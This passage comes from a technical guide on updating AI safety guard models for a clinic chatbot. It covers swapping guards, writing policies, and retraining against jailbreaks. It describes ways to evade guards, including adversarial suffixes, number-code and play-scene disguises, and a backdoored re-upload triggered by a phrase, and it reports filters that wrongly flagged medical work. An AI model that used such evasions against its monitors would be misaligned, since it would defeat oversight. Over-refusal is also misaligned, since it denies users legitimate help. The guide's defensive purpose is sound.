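Version 2 has a higher F1 than version 4 on nine of the twelve sets, all except the three from social media. On the GDPR set, version 2 caught 60.2% of the harmful examples and version 4 caught 3.4%. That is a large loss for a European clinic that wants its guard to flag requests to misuse patients' records.

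F1 exaggerates version 2's lead on some parts of the benchmark. When half the examples are harmful, a guard that flags everything has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7. Version 2 scored below that on legal practice, where its F1 and its recall of 86.6% imply that it also flagged roughly nine in ten harmless examples. On the GDPR set, the same calculation gives a false-positive rate of roughly 27%, so its advantage there looks real. Many of the benchmark's rules also lie outside the taxonomy Meta trained its guards on, so the guards can hardly be expected to enforce them.

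A comparison of model sizes has a similar problem. Kang and colleagues report that the 1B version of Llama Guard 3 beat the 8B version, with an average F1 of 0.485 against 0.423, and take this as evidence that a smaller guard can be the better choice. But the 1B model's scores imply a precision of about 50% on every set, no better than random guessing. The model may be very weak on this material, or the test may have prompted it badly. Either way, an operator short of memory shouldn't switch to the 1B model because of that average.

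A guard's results on ordinary examples also poorly predict its resistance to attack. The researchers took harmful examples that five of the stronger guards had all flagged and added text optimised to mislead a guard. Granite Guardian 5B then missed 92.8% of them and WildGuard missed 19.8%, although the two had similar F1 scores before the attack.

### What can break in a swap

A new guard can fail because the application still treats it like the old one, and the most dangerous failures produce no error message. Suppose the clinic's application blocks a message when the guard's output contains the word "unsafe". If the clinic replaces Llama Guard with Granite Guardian, which answers "Yes" or "No", the application never finds that word and lets every message through. It would be safer for the application to block any message whose verdict it doesn't recognise.

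The same category code can mean something different in a newer release. In version 2 of Llama Guard, S9 stood for hate and S10 for suicide and self-harm. Version 3 inserted defamation at S5 and moved the later categories down, so S9 became indiscriminate weapons, S10 hate, and S11 suicide and self-harm. After the upgrade, an application that shows a crisis line's number whenever it sees S10 would show it to people who post slurs instead of people who talk about killing themselves. Categories can also disappear. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-1B* describes thirteen categories and leaves out code interpreter abuse, so an operator who moves from the 8B model to the 1B model to save memory loses that check.

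A new guard release can require code changes even when its publisher promises compatibility. In *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, Meta calls the newer version of its tool for detecting prompt injections and jailbreaks a "drop-in replacement." The first version had separate labels for the two kinds of attack, but the second has only benign and malicious, so an application that handles injections differently from jailbreaks needs new code.

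The prompt template also needs checking, since a guard works best with the format used in its training. According to OpenRouter's *Meta*, a listing for Llama Guard 2, developers get the best results by sending the guard a complete raw prompt instead of using the usual chat interface. A chat interface adds its own markers around each message, which may interfere with a template that the application has already filled in. Meta's sample code for Llama Guard 4 instead uses the software library to build the prompt from a list of messages. An operator who reuses the old code with the new guard may still get "safe" and "unsafe" answers, but with lower accuracy.

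A newer guard may also require an update to the library that runs it. When Llama Guard 4 came out, Hugging Face told users to install a preview release of its Transformers library. If the base model uses the same installation, the operator also has to test the base model with the new release, and the two models are less independent.

The operator also has to retune the threshold, because the same score can mean different things on two guards. Kang and colleagues chose not to use scores in their benchmark, partly because they found no clear evidence that the probabilities from guards like Llama Guard are calibrated estimates of harm.

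Version 4 needs about 24 GB of memory, up from about 16 GB for version 3, not counting the working memory that each request takes. Meta says version 4 runs on a single graphics processor, but it needs one with more memory than version 3 did.

Each version also comes with its own licence. The Llama 4 licence requires anyone who redistributes the guard, or a product containing it, to display "Built with Llama". If the operator breaks its terms, the licence ends and the operator must delete the model. Downloading from another site may add conditions. For example, NVIDIA offers Llama Guard 4 under its own community licence in addition to Meta's.

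### Compressed copies and re-uploads

Operators often save memory with quantised copies, which store each parameter with fewer bits. Meta published an 8-bit copy of Llama Guard 3 that is about 40% smaller. In Meta's tests, recall fell from 93.1% to 92.5% on English responses and from 80.5% to 78.5% on responses in other languages, while the false-positive rates hardly changed. The drop in recall is small, and operators know about it in advance because Meta measured it.

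Copies from other people rarely come with such measurements. *LlamaGuard-7B-AWQ*, published by TheBloke, is a 4-bit copy of the first Llama Guard that takes up 3.89 GB. Its instructions give a general chat template with a blank for the prompt. If an operator fills the blank with only the user's message, the prompt lacks the task and the list of categories. For version 4, an individual account, tengsnake, publishes *Llama Guard 4 12B NVFP4*, named after a 4-bit format from NVIDIA. Another account, project-free-llama, has re-uploaded the guard with Meta's model card.

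People may use re-uploaded copies of Llama Guard 4 because Meta's page requires their full legal name, date of birth and organisation before they can download it. But whoever re-uploads a guard can alter it, for example by fine-tuning it to answer "safe" whenever a certain phrase appears. Ordinary tests would miss this because the guard would behave normally on messages without the phrase. An operator can check that a copy is exact by comparing its checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents, with the original's. A quantised copy fails this check even if nobody has tampered with it, because quantising changes the file's contents. The safest option is to download the publisher's weights and quantise them locally.

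### How to swap a guard safely

Hugging Face's instructions for deploying the new base model, in Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), suit guards too. They call for confirming the exact repository and an "immutable revision", keeping the previous configuration so that it can be restored, and claiming success only after every check has passed. For a guard, the clinic could work through these steps:

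1. Record the exact revision of the old guard and of the new one, and set the software to load only those.
2. Run the new guard on logged traffic while the old guard still decides what to block.
3. Choose a new threshold from the results.
4. Read the messages on which the two guards disagree.
5. Test the new guard on known attacks, including the one that prompted the swap.
6. Switch over, and keep everything needed to switch back.

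Pinning an exact revision matters because publishers change files without changing a model's name. Meta's first compressed copies of Muse Glimmer contained a prompt template that could leave conflicting instructions in the prompt. Meta corrected the template and told people to download the files again. Operators who had recorded only the model's name couldn't tell which template they were using.

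The new guard should receive the same input as the old one, so for response checks the log must contain the user's message as well as the answer. Since the log may include patients' health problems, the clinic should run the test on its own server. Versions 3 and 4 of Llama Guard together need about 40 GB of memory. If the server can't hold both, the clinic can run the new guard overnight on the saved log.

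Suppose the log has 10,000 messages and the old guard flagged 300 of them. At a threshold of 0.5, the new guard flags 520. The clinic sorts the messages by the new guard's score and raises the threshold until that guard also flags 300. Both guards flag 210 of the same messages, which leaves 90 that only the old guard flagged and 90 that only the new one did. To compare the guards, someone needs to read only those 180 messages, because both guards classify the other 9,820 the same way.

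If 12 of the first 90 and 25 of the second 90 are harmful, the new guard catches 13 more harmful messages and, with the same number of flags, raises 13 fewer false alarms. The clinic could then lower the threshold slightly to catch more. It should also split the count by language, because the new guard could catch more harmful messages overall but fewer from Spanish speakers, as the change from version 2 to version 3 suggests.

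This comparison can't reveal harmful messages that both guards miss, because the reader never sees them. A month of logs from a clinic with well-behaved patients may also contain no jailbreaks. The clinic therefore needs a separate file of known attacks, with some reworded versions of each so that a guard can't pass just by recognising the exact text. The clinic can add new jailbreaks to this file as it hears of them, and reuse the file for every later swap.

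Switching back to the old guard requires its weights, template, threshold, list of category codes and the library version it ran on, so it's best to store them together and practise restoring them once. Switching back also brings back any weakness the new guard fixed. If the new guard stops the attack but blocks too many harmless questions, the clinic may do better to keep it and raise the threshold, as long as the attack still scores above the new value.

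## Changing the guard by rewriting its policy

Some guards receive their rules as input with every message, so an operator can change what they block without installing new weights. Editing the rules takes minutes and requires nothing from the publisher. How much an edit can fix depends on whether the guard learned to apply unfamiliar rules or only to recognise a fixed list of harms.

### Dropping categories from Llama Guard

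Llama Guard offers a limited version of this, because it classifies text using the list of categories in its prompt. If the clinic's guard keeps blocking questions about a politician's health policy, the clinic can delete the elections category (S13) from the list. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a platform that lets an application choose the categories and the threshold for each request. A hospital could use it to check patients' messages against every category and its researchers' messages against only a few.

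Deleting a category only makes a guard more permissive, but an operator who hears of a new attack usually needs a stricter guard. The operator can add a fifteenth category to Llama Guard 3's list, but Meta trained the guard on fourteen, so it may apply the new one poorly. Some guards don't apply added rules at all. In the tests for *AdaGuard* (2026), Qwen3Guard received a written policy with each message but still classified the messages by its own taxonomy.

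Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard is a compromise between the two designs. It has 28 built-in risk categories, and the operator can add a category or widen an existing one in the prompt. The developers trained it for this by having another language model invent temporary rules for existing examples, so that the correct label depended on the rules in the prompt (Alibaba-AAIG, *YuFeng-XGuard*, 2026).

### How gpt-oss-safeguard applies a policy

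OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard as a research preview on October 29, 2025. The operator supplies the whole policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts this with an ordinary safety classifier, which learns from thousands of examples that people labelled under a policy but is not given the policy itself. Changing the policy requires retraining that classifier.

The application gives the guard the policy in the system message and the content to judge in the user message. The guard writes its reasoning first, then its verdict in a separate channel, so the application can act on the verdict without searching through the reasoning. The operator can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. Higher effort lets the guard reason at greater length about rules that interact, but takes longer.

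A sample policy in OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* shows why reasoning might help. The policy is meant to protect teenagers from dangerous online challenges, including one that involves taking too much Benadryl, an allergy medicine. Under the policy, "Where can I buy Benadryl?" is safe, but "Where can I buy Benadryl to try the challenge?" is a violation. To tell them apart, the guard has to connect an ordinary shopping question with the rule against helping someone get materials for a challenge. When a verdict looks wrong, an operator can read the reasoning and may find that the guard misapplied a definition.

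OpenAI developed the approach for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. It trained that model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its judgments under a policy matched those of human experts. When OpenAI launches a new model, it often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. A self-hosting operator could similarly write a broad rule on the first day of a new attack, then add exceptions after seeing what the rule blocks by mistake.

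The guard comes in two sizes, both fine-tuned from OpenAI's gpt-oss models and limited to text. OpenAI reports that the larger has 117 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion of them for each token, while the smaller has 21 billion and uses 3.6 billion.

### OpenAI's tests and where trained classifiers do better

OpenAI's hardest test gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right under all of them. Both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard beat the original gpt-oss models and gpt-5-thinking, a much more general OpenAI model. OpenAI used its own policies and labels, so the result shows that the training worked for its style of policy, but it's weaker evidence that the training works for a rule written by a clinic manager.

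The results on two public datasets were closer. On a moderation dataset that OpenAI published in 2022, gpt-oss-safeguard slightly outperformed every other model tested, though its lead over Safety Reasoner was not statistically significant. On ToxicChat, a collection of real users' messages to an open-source chatbot, Safety Reasoner and gpt-5-thinking did slightly better than gpt-oss-safeguard. For that test, OpenAI used only a short handwritten prompt adapted from its policies.

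OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* also includes a multilingual evaluation, but it tests how the model answers users in a chat. OpenAI cautions that this doesn't directly assess how well the model classifies content under a written policy, so a clinic with Spanish-speaking patients would have to run its own tests of the guard in Spanish.

OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests that training one may be worth the time for more complex risks. The guard can also be slow and expensive to run, so OpenAI internally uses small classifiers to pick out the content that needs a closer look. OpenAI has found that reading a policy is most useful when a harm is new or changing, or when developers lack the examples to train a classifier. An operator is usually in that position just after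 a new attack appears.

### Shieldstral and its yes-or-no questions

Mistral AI's Shieldstral, released on August 4, 2026, takes a short question instead of a full policy document. Each request has three fields. The first sets the context and strictness, the second contains one yes-or-no question, such as "Does this content promote violence?", and the third contains the text or image to judge. The guard outputs a single token with no reasoning. The application turns the logits for "yes" and "no" into a score with the two-way formula given earlier.

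Mistral AI advises operators to send a separate request for each policy. This makes it easy to see which policy a message broke, but false alarms add up. If an application checks ten policies and each check wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, independently of the others, the application will flag about 9.6% of harmless messages (1 − 0.99¹⁰). To get a single verdict, the operator can instead list the categories in the first field and ask whether the content is unsafe.

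A guard that answers questions must check for the specific harm it is asked about, not just for any harm. If asked whether a message promotes violence, it should answer "no" when the message promotes only tax fraud. To teach this distinction, *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) converts public datasets into 45.2 million text examples in the three-field format, and pairs the same harmful text with questions about the harm it contains and about harms it doesn't.

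Public datasets rarely separate closely related harms, so the researchers generated another 4.4 million examples. They gave a language model a harmless text, a target category and a similar "sibling" category. The model rewrote the text to fit the target but not the sibling, and wrote a question about each category. One rewritten text urges someone to wait until people are asleep, then set the place on fire. For this text, Shieldstral learned to answer "yes" to the question about encouraging violence and "no" to the one about the sibling category.

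This second step improved the model's F1 on a test with rules that differed from the training categories. Trained on public data alone, the model had an F1 of 61.1% because it caught only 46.0% of violations. Adding the generated examples raised recall to 95.0% and F1 to 84.4%, but lowered precision from 90.8% to 75.9%. The researchers then averaged the weights of these two versions with those of a general-purpose model, which raised precision to 92.0% and F1 to 88.7% but lowered recall to 85.7%.

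### The benchmark scores

Mistral AI compared Shieldstral with other guards on public safety benchmarks and on a new test of unfamiliar rules. The table shows F1 scores, in percent, for the public benchmarks. The average for Llama Guard 4 comes from The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models*.

| Test | Shieldstral | gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
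| Average of the text benchmarks | 84.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |
| ToxicChat (prompts) | 84.1 | 79.8 | 51.0 |
| Aegis v2 (responses) | 87.2 | 75.2 | 64.7 |
| OpenAI Moderation (prompts) | 81.4 | 84.0 | 73.9 |
| RTP-LX (prompts in 28 languages) | 70.3 | 83.9 | 43.9 |

The first two guards tie overall but differ widely on individual benchmarks. Shieldstral leads by 12 points on Aegis v2 responses and trails by almost 14 on the multilingual RTP-LX prompts. Its developers list twelve supported languages, and it does poorly on Indonesian prompts.

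Qwen3Guard also has a fixed taxonomy and averaged 84.0%, less than a point behind the leaders, so Llama Guard 4's low average doesn't show that fixed taxonomies are inferior in general. These benchmarks mostly contain familiar harms, which a guard with a fixed taxonomy can learn in advance.

To test the guards on unfamiliar rules, the researchers designed a separate taxonomy of 52 narrow categories, each with one fixed question. They used different language models from those that generated the training data. Each category has examples that fit it and others that fit only its sibling category, so a guard that flags everything harmful scores poorly. On this test, gpt-oss-safeguard 20B scored 94.1%, Nemotron 3.5 scored 91.8% and Shieldstral scored 91.3%.

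Mistral AI built Shieldstral, one of the guards it compared, and designed the test with the same contrastive method it had used in training. An OpenAI model still came first, which makes it less likely that the test simply favoured Shieldstral. A bigger concern is that ten of the test's twelve broad groups have a rough counterpart in Shieldstral's training taxonomy, though none of the 52 narrow categories matches exactly. The test therefore measures performance on familiar harms with new boundaries more than on harms nobody had thought of. It also has no jailbreak category, because the researchers left that to other benchmarks.

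### Writing a rule for a new kind of fraud

Suppose a patient tells the clinic about a text message asking for $40 to keep an appointment, though the clinic never asks for deposits. Staff search the chatbot's log and find that someone used it to write the message in the clinic's style. The guard let the message through because its policy covered threats and self-harm but not posing as the clinic.

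A staff member drafts a rule in the four parts that OpenAI recommends, namely instructions, definitions, criteria and examples. After some revision, it reads roughly like this:

- Instructions: Decide whether the final message asks for, or gives, help with a fake payment request. Return only 1 (violation) or 0 (safe).
- Definition: A fake payment request is a message that appears to come from the clinic and asks a patient for money or card details to keep an appointment.
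- Violation: Writing, translating or improving a fake payment request.
- Safe: Asking whether a payment request is genuine, reporting one, or asking how to pay a bill.
- Borderline examples: "Make this sound more official: pay $40 to keep your appointment" is 1. "I got a text telling me to pay $40 to keep my appointment. Is it real?" is 0.

The clinic tests each draft on 100 messages that staff have labelled by hand, 40 of them requests for help with the fraud and 60 harmless. Since staff have found only one real case, they write most of the other examples themselves. These results are invented for illustration:

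| Draft | Fraud requests flagged, of 40 | Harmless messages flagged, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, violation only | 31 | 14 |
| Exceptions and borderline examples added | 30 | 3 |
| Definition widened from "deposit" to any payment or card details | 36 | 3 |

The first draft of the policy has a recall of 78% and a false-positive rate of 23%. Eleven of its 14 false alarms come from worried patients who pasted the fraudulent text into the chat to ask whether it was real. Adding exceptions removes those false alarms but lets through one fraudster who claims to be reporting a scam. Six of the ten requests that the second draft misses ask for a "booking fee" or a "card check" instead of a deposit, so staff widen the definition to include these. The final draft has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%.

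These figures overstate the rule's accuracy, because staff revised it after looking at the same messages. The clinic should test it again on messages that nobody used while writing it. If it flags 17 of 20 new fraud requests, the measured recall is 85%, but with so few examples, the true recall could plausibly be from about 62% to 97%. The clinic should also rerun its file of known attacks, since OpenAI has found that each additional policy in the prompt slightly reduces accuracy.

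Exceptions are especially important in medicine, where harmless work can sound dangerous. According to The Decoder, a medical physicist said Claude Fable 5 was unusable because his work often involves the word "nuclear", and other users reported that the model's filter had flagged MRI analysis as bioterrorism. Customers of a hosted model have to wait for the provider to correct such mistakes, but a clinic that runs its own guard model can add a line about radiology to its policy the same day.

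With Shieldstral, the clinic would turn the rule into a question, such as "Does this message help someone pose as the clinic to collect a payment?", and put the definition in the context field. The choice of guard could matter because the clinic's case involves both consumer fraud and identity deception. In the test of unfamiliar rules, Calvi and colleagues report an F1 of 93.8% for Shieldstral on consumer fraud but only 77.9% on identity deception, where gpt-oss-safeguard scored 96.0%.

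### Missing rules and failed recognition

With the clinic's final draft of the policy, the guard still misses four fraud requests. Suppose two are written in a simple code that replaces each letter with a number, and two ask for a play scene in which a receptionist reads the payment request aloud. The policy already prohibits all four, but the guard doesn't recognise them as requests for help with fraud.

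A guard may label a harmful message "safe" because its policy lacks a rule or because it fails to recognize that the message breaks one. Rewriting the policy can fix only the first problem. To tell which happened, the clinic can restate the missed request in plain words and run it again under the same policy. If the guard flags the plain version, the rule works and the guard failed to recognize the disguised request. If the plain version also passes, the rule is missing or unclear.

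An operator can sometimes write a rule against the disguise itself. The clinic could block all messages written in number codes, because patients have no reason to use them. This works only for disguises that the operator can describe and that harmless users rarely need. A ban on plays would be harder to justify for a school's chatbot, and an attacker could switch to a poem or an invented language. Mistral AI warns that Shieldstral can be less reliable on encoded or transliterated text and on very long documents. A more detailed fraud rule won't improve the guard's ability to decode text.

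Some requests contain too little information for any rule to work. Under OpenAI's sample policy, a teenager who wants Benadryl for a challenge can ask where to buy it without mentioning the challenge. Someone with hay fever could ask the same question, so a rule that blocked the teenager would block them too.

Rewriting the policy therefore works well against new kinds of misuse but poorly against new jailbreaks. The high scores on unfamiliar rules apply only to new kinds of misuse, since that test contained no jailbreaks. When a guard fails to recognise a disguised request, someone usually has to train it on examples of the disguise or install a guard that already recognises it.

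### Long and conflicting policies

Each new attack gives the operator a reason to add another rule, so the policy grows. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-safeguard can give reasonable results with policies of around 10,000 tokens, but early tests suggest that 400 to 600 tokens works best. That is a few hundred words, or perhaps three or four rules as detailed as the clinic's.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests how well guards handle longer policies. The benchmark has 1,000 conversations, each with three policies of increasing difficulty. The first has about 16 independent rules. The second has about 29, including exceptions that cancel other rules and conditions that make them stricter. The third has 33 rules written in the vocabulary of an invented policy framework. A guard must name exactly the rules that a conversation breaks, usually five to seven. The table shows how often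 gpt-oss-safeguard 120B identified the full set correctly.

| Policy | Whole policy at once | One rule at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 38.6% | 46.5% |
| Exceptions and conditions added | 2.0% | 42.3% |
| Invented framework | 0.2% | 8.0% |

The task is stricter than most operators need, because one correctly identified violation is enough to block a message. Even a guard that judged each rule correctly 94% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 16 right only about 37% of the time (0.94¹⁶). Under the same assumption, a fall to 2.0% would require accuracy on each rule to drop to about 78%, so exceptions and conditions clearly make the guard's job harder.

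Checking one rule at a time recovers most of the loss on the second policy, but Zhang and colleagues had already organised the relevant context for each rule. The clinic would have to work out which exceptions belong with which rules, then run the guard once per rule on every message. Splitting the policy helps much less with the invented framework. That result probably matters most for organisations with specialised internal terms, since most new rules use ordinary words such as "payment" and "patient".

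Language models wrote all the conversations and policies, and the researchers didn't measure how well people do on the same task, though expert reviewers agreed with over 90% of the labels they sampled. Results differ widely among guards that accept custom rules. DynaGuard, an 8B model, got every independent rule right in only 6.5% of cases, even when it judged the rules one at a time. An operator therefore can't assume that a guard that accepts a custom policy will follow it well.

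It is easy to write conflicting rules by accident. Under OpenAI's sample spam policy, the guard should lower the severity by one level when a case is unclear, but assign the highest severity to financial harm or fraud. Both rules fit a message that might be fraud, and OpenAI doesn't specify which takes priority. Elsewhere in its guide, OpenAI advises operators to state which rule takes priority in a conflict and to send ambiguous cases to a person.

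### Operators who write weak policies

Writing the policy becomes the operator's job instead of the publisher's, and the operator may never have written one. OpenAI says that defining policies that accurately capture risks to teenagers is one of the biggest challenges developers face. Vague wording often causes trouble, and OpenAI advises against words such as "generally" and "usually". A rule such as "Block messages that are usually suspicious" doesn't define what the clinic finds suspicious, so the guard may interpret it differently from one message to the next.

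Omissions are more dangerous because nothing draws attention to them. If the clinic replaces Llama Guard with gpt-oss-safeguard and gives it only the fraud rule, it loses the checks for weapons, suicide and everything else in Llama Guard's taxonomy. It would be safer to keep Llama Guard and run gpt-oss-safeguard alongside it with the fraud rule, blocking any message that either guard flags. The clinic would then have two guards to run and two sources of false alarms, but a mistake in the new rule couldn't weaken the old checks.

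Operators can use ready-made policies instead of writing all of their own. OpenAI has published a set of teen-safety policies that works with gpt-oss-safeguard and other reasoning models. It covers six areas, including graphic violence, dangerous challenges and age-restricted goods. Operators could also share rules for new attacks. A rule is a page of text, so a clinic that has tested one could email it to other clinics the same day, whereas a new version of Llama Guard is a download of about 24 GB.

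Each recipient still has to read the rule and test it on its own messages. OpenAI's policy on dangerous activities, for example, prohibits instructing teenagers to perform medical procedures at home without professional supervision. A diabetes clinic that adopted it unchanged might block its chatbot from explaining to a 15-year-old patient how to inject insulin.

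## Retraining the guard on newly observed attacks

When a guard fails to recognise a disguised request, an operator with the right skills can fine-tune it on examples of the disguise without waiting for the publisher. Fine-tuning changes the guard's weights, so it takes more work than editing a policy. One observed attack of each kind can be enough to start.

### From a missed attack to a retrained guard

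The clinic's guard missed four requests for help with fraud, two written in a number code and two written as scenes from a play. To train the guard on them, staff first search the log for similar requests and label each one harmful or harmless. They also remove patients' names, since a model can memorise parts of its training data.

Four requests are too few for retraining, because the guard might learn only those exact texts. The clinic can use another language model to write variants that keep the disguise but change the request, such as a play scene about a fake invoice instead of a fake deposit. Staff have to remove the variants that lose the disguise or the harmful request.

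The training set also needs harmless examples that resemble the attacks. If every play scene asks for help with fraud, the guard can score perfectly by flagging all plays. The clinic could add a birthday greeting in number code and a play scene in which a receptionist reschedules an appointment. It should also include ordinary messages and older attacks, because a model trained only on new material can get worse at what it could already do.

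Staff then fine-tune the guard and test it on messages they kept out of training. The training and test sets shouldn't share underlying requests. If the fake invoice appears in both, a high score may mean only that the guard has memorised it. Fine-tuning can also create new false positives, so the test set needs plenty of harmless messages. After choosing a threshold, the clinic can deploy the retrained guard as it would a publisher's new release, keeping the previous version ready to restore.

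### The Rapid Response experiment

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a defence could learn to block a whole class of jailbreaks from a handful of examples. The paper proposed this as an alternative to building a defence that resists every attack from the start, because attackers had publicly broken even leading defences within hours of release.

The researchers used six known attack strategies, including encoding a request, placing it inside another task and leading up to it over several messages. They also made an altered version of each strategy, such as one with a different code, to simulate attackers who adapt when the defence changes. The training attacks, the unaltered test attacks and the altered test attacks each used a separate set of 100 harmful requests.

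The attacks targeted GPT-4o and two smaller open-weight models, with Llama Guard 2 checking the prompts. For each strategy, Llama 3.1 70B made 1,000 attempts to write new attacks in the style of an observed one. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 on the resulting 5,000 to 6,000 attacks and an equal number of harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of messages to ChatGPT.

They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights in place and trains a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W, the corrected matrix is

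W′ = W + (α / r) × B × A

where training adjusts only the two thin matrices A and B, r is their rank, and α sets the size of the correction. Here r was 8 and α was 32. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers, but its A and B together contain only 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Training made a single pass through the data in batches of 32, which comes to about 375 updates at most.

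Fine-tuning on one observed attack per strategy reduced the success rate of familiar attacks by an average of 99.6% and that of altered attacks by 93.6%, relative to the original rate. An attack that had worked half the time would now work about 0.2% of the time in its familiar form and 3.2% in its altered form. If attempts are independent, an attacker who tries the altered form twenty times would still have about a 48% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.968²⁰).

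Adding generated variants, with 1,000 attempts per strategy, cut the average attack success rate across familiar and altered attacks from 12% to about 1.3%. The choice of model to write the variants mattered less. Peng and colleagues tried models from 8B to 405B, and the strongest gave a success rate about 40% lower than the weakest, though the improvement wasn't steady. A clinic that can't run a 70B model could therefore use a smaller one and accept a somewhat weaker guard.

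The researchers also had a language model write regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. These worked well on familiar attacks, but when the attacks changed, they became much less effective, losing more ground than the fine-tuned guard did. A pattern may still be useful for the first few days. *LlamaFirewall* (2025) describes Meta's open-source framework for protecting AI agents, models that can take actions such as running code. Any developer who can write a regular expression or a prompt can update its scanners, so an operator could block the exact attack at once and retrain the guard afterwards.

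After training, Peng and colleagues adjusted the guard's threshold to keep the refusal rate on the training data unchanged. Refusals of harmless WildChat messages outside the training data rose only slightly. But the researchers acknowledge that the guard may have partly adapted to WildChat, which supplied the harmless messages for both training and testing. Those messages had also been filtered for inappropriate content, so they were a weak test of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

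Anthropic's new classifier for Claude Fable 5 provides some supporting evidence from a live product, since its reported block rate of over 99% is close to the result for familiar attacks. It also raises more false alarms on coding requests, a problem that WildChat's mostly ordinary messages might not have revealed.

### Repeated retraining with DARWIN-Guard

Attackers can adapt again after each update, so *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the cycle of attack and retraining, starting from Qwen3Guard 8B. Its automated attacker keeps a growing pool of ways to disguise prompts. For each training prompt, the attacker tries disguises until the current guard misclassifies the prompt or the attempt limit is reached. The guard then trains on the original and disguised prompts together, and the attacker searches for weaknesses in the updated guard.

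Training minimises the sum of two errors:

loss = −ln p(disguised) − ln p(original)

where p is the probability that the guard gives to the correct label, and the loss is averaged over many prompts. If the guard gives the correct label a probability of 0.1 on the disguised prompt and 0.9 on the original, the errors are about 2.30 and 0.11. Most of the pressure to change comes from the disguised prompt, but the second term penalises the guard if it starts to get the plain version wrong.

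The finished guard had an average recall of 95.0% on nine sets of harmful prompts, compared with 84.7% for Qwen3Guard. Any training on disguised prompts would have produced some of this gain. To measure the benefit of repeating the cycle, Qi and colleagues trained another copy of the guard on the same number of examples from a fixed set, generated by the final version of the attacker. Its recall was 89.6%, so repeating the cycle added 5.4 percentage points.

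Repeated retraining also helped against attacks unlike those in training. The researchers held back entire families of attack and tested them on successive versions of the guard. The attacks' success rate fell from 54% to 26% as the pool of disguises grew from 50 to 200, but only to 49% when the pool stayed at 50. That about a quarter of these attacks still succeeded qualifies the Rapid Response result, which came from variations on strategies the guard had already seen.

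Removing harmless examples from training produced the clearest warning for operators. The table shows how many harmless prompts each version let through on two tests, the first made up of everyday practical questions and the second of harmless requests on sensitive topics.

| Harmless prompts in training | Everyday questions passed | Sensitive-topic requests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Included, with disguises | 98.8% | 80.0% |
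| Included, without disguises | 81.5% | 59.0% |
| None | 58.2% | 25.0% |

Recall rose when the researchers removed the disguised harmless prompts from the training data, so an operator who looked only at recall would have chosen a worse guard. The version trained without any harmless prompts blocked more than four in ten everyday questions. Even the best version blocked one in five harmless requests on sensitive topics, which could be a serious problem for a clinic.

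An operator can download DARWIN-Guard instead of running the whole process, but should test the copy it gets. On the JailbreakHub collection of jailbreaks, the research paper reports a recall of 95.2%, while the model card from ZJU-Safety, the account that publishes the guard, reports 83.2%. Both report 80.4% for Qwen3Guard, so the improvement is either 14.8 or 2.8 points. The card also reports an average of 91.6% over twelve test sets, compared with 85.9% for Qwen3Guard.

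### Adding a small classifier to a frozen guard

Fine-tuning can change a guard's verdicts on messages that have nothing to do with the new attack. Training a separate classification head avoids this because the guard's own weights stay frozen. The head is a small network that takes the guard's embedding at the last token, a list of numbers representing the text, and produces its own score. If the head causes problems, the operator can remove it and the original guard will work as before.

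Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *SingGuard-NSFA*, describe heads with a single hidden layer. Apart from dropout, which randomly switches off some units during training, a head calculates

h = ReLU(LayerNorm(W₁e + b₁)) and z = W₂h + b₂

where e is the embedding and z contains two logits, one for each answer. LayerNorm rescales the 64 numbers in the hidden layer, and ReLU replaces negative ones with zero. The embedding in Llama Guard 3 8B has 4,096 numbers, so a head for it has about 262,000 parameters, or roughly 0.003% of the guard's 8 billion.

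The Ant Group researchers attached such heads to a frozen Llama Guard 3. They trained five heads to detect threats in requests to AI agents, such as prompt injection and attempts to steal confidential data, and two to detect dangerous or leaked material in agents' responses. The table compares the guard with and without these heads. The false-positive rates are calculated from the published scores and test-set sizes.

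| Test | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 52.5% → 94.1% | 2% → 23% | 67.7% → 85.2% |
| Responses | 77.1% → 94.0% | 7% → 9% | 83.6% → 92.4% |
| Requests from other teams' benchmarks | 87.0% → 97.3% | 51% → 64% | 82.3% → 85.3% |

The first row contains the largest gain, 17.6 points of F1, but the guard also flagged about ten times as many harmless requests. Many of those requests resembled harmful ones, so the rate on ordinary messages would probably be much lower. Still, some of the gain may come from flagging more requests overall. Peng and colleagues controlled for this by holding the refusal rate steady, but in this comparison it rose. The result on responses is more convincing because recall rose by 17 points while the false-positive rate rose by only about two.

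The gain was only 3.0 points on the test built from other teams' benchmarks. Li and colleagues created the other two tests, the training data and the list of threats, and they warn that this may have inflated their results. They trained the request heads on about 935,000 synthetic examples from 74 language models. The experiment shows that a head can give an old guard a new ability, but it doesn't show that one observed attack and a few thousand variants are enough to train that head.

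Adding heads causes little delay because the guard processes each message only once, regardless of the number of heads. On a 0.8B guard, going from 5 heads to 50,000 added about 9 milliseconds. False alarms are a more practical limit on the number of heads. If the application blocks a message whenever any head flags it, each new head adds its own false alarms, as separate policies do. A head is also limited to the information in the frozen guard's embedding of the text. If the guard can't interpret a number code, that embedding may not contain enough information to distinguish a coded fraud request from a coded birthday greeting.

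### Distilling a guard that runs on an ordinary processor

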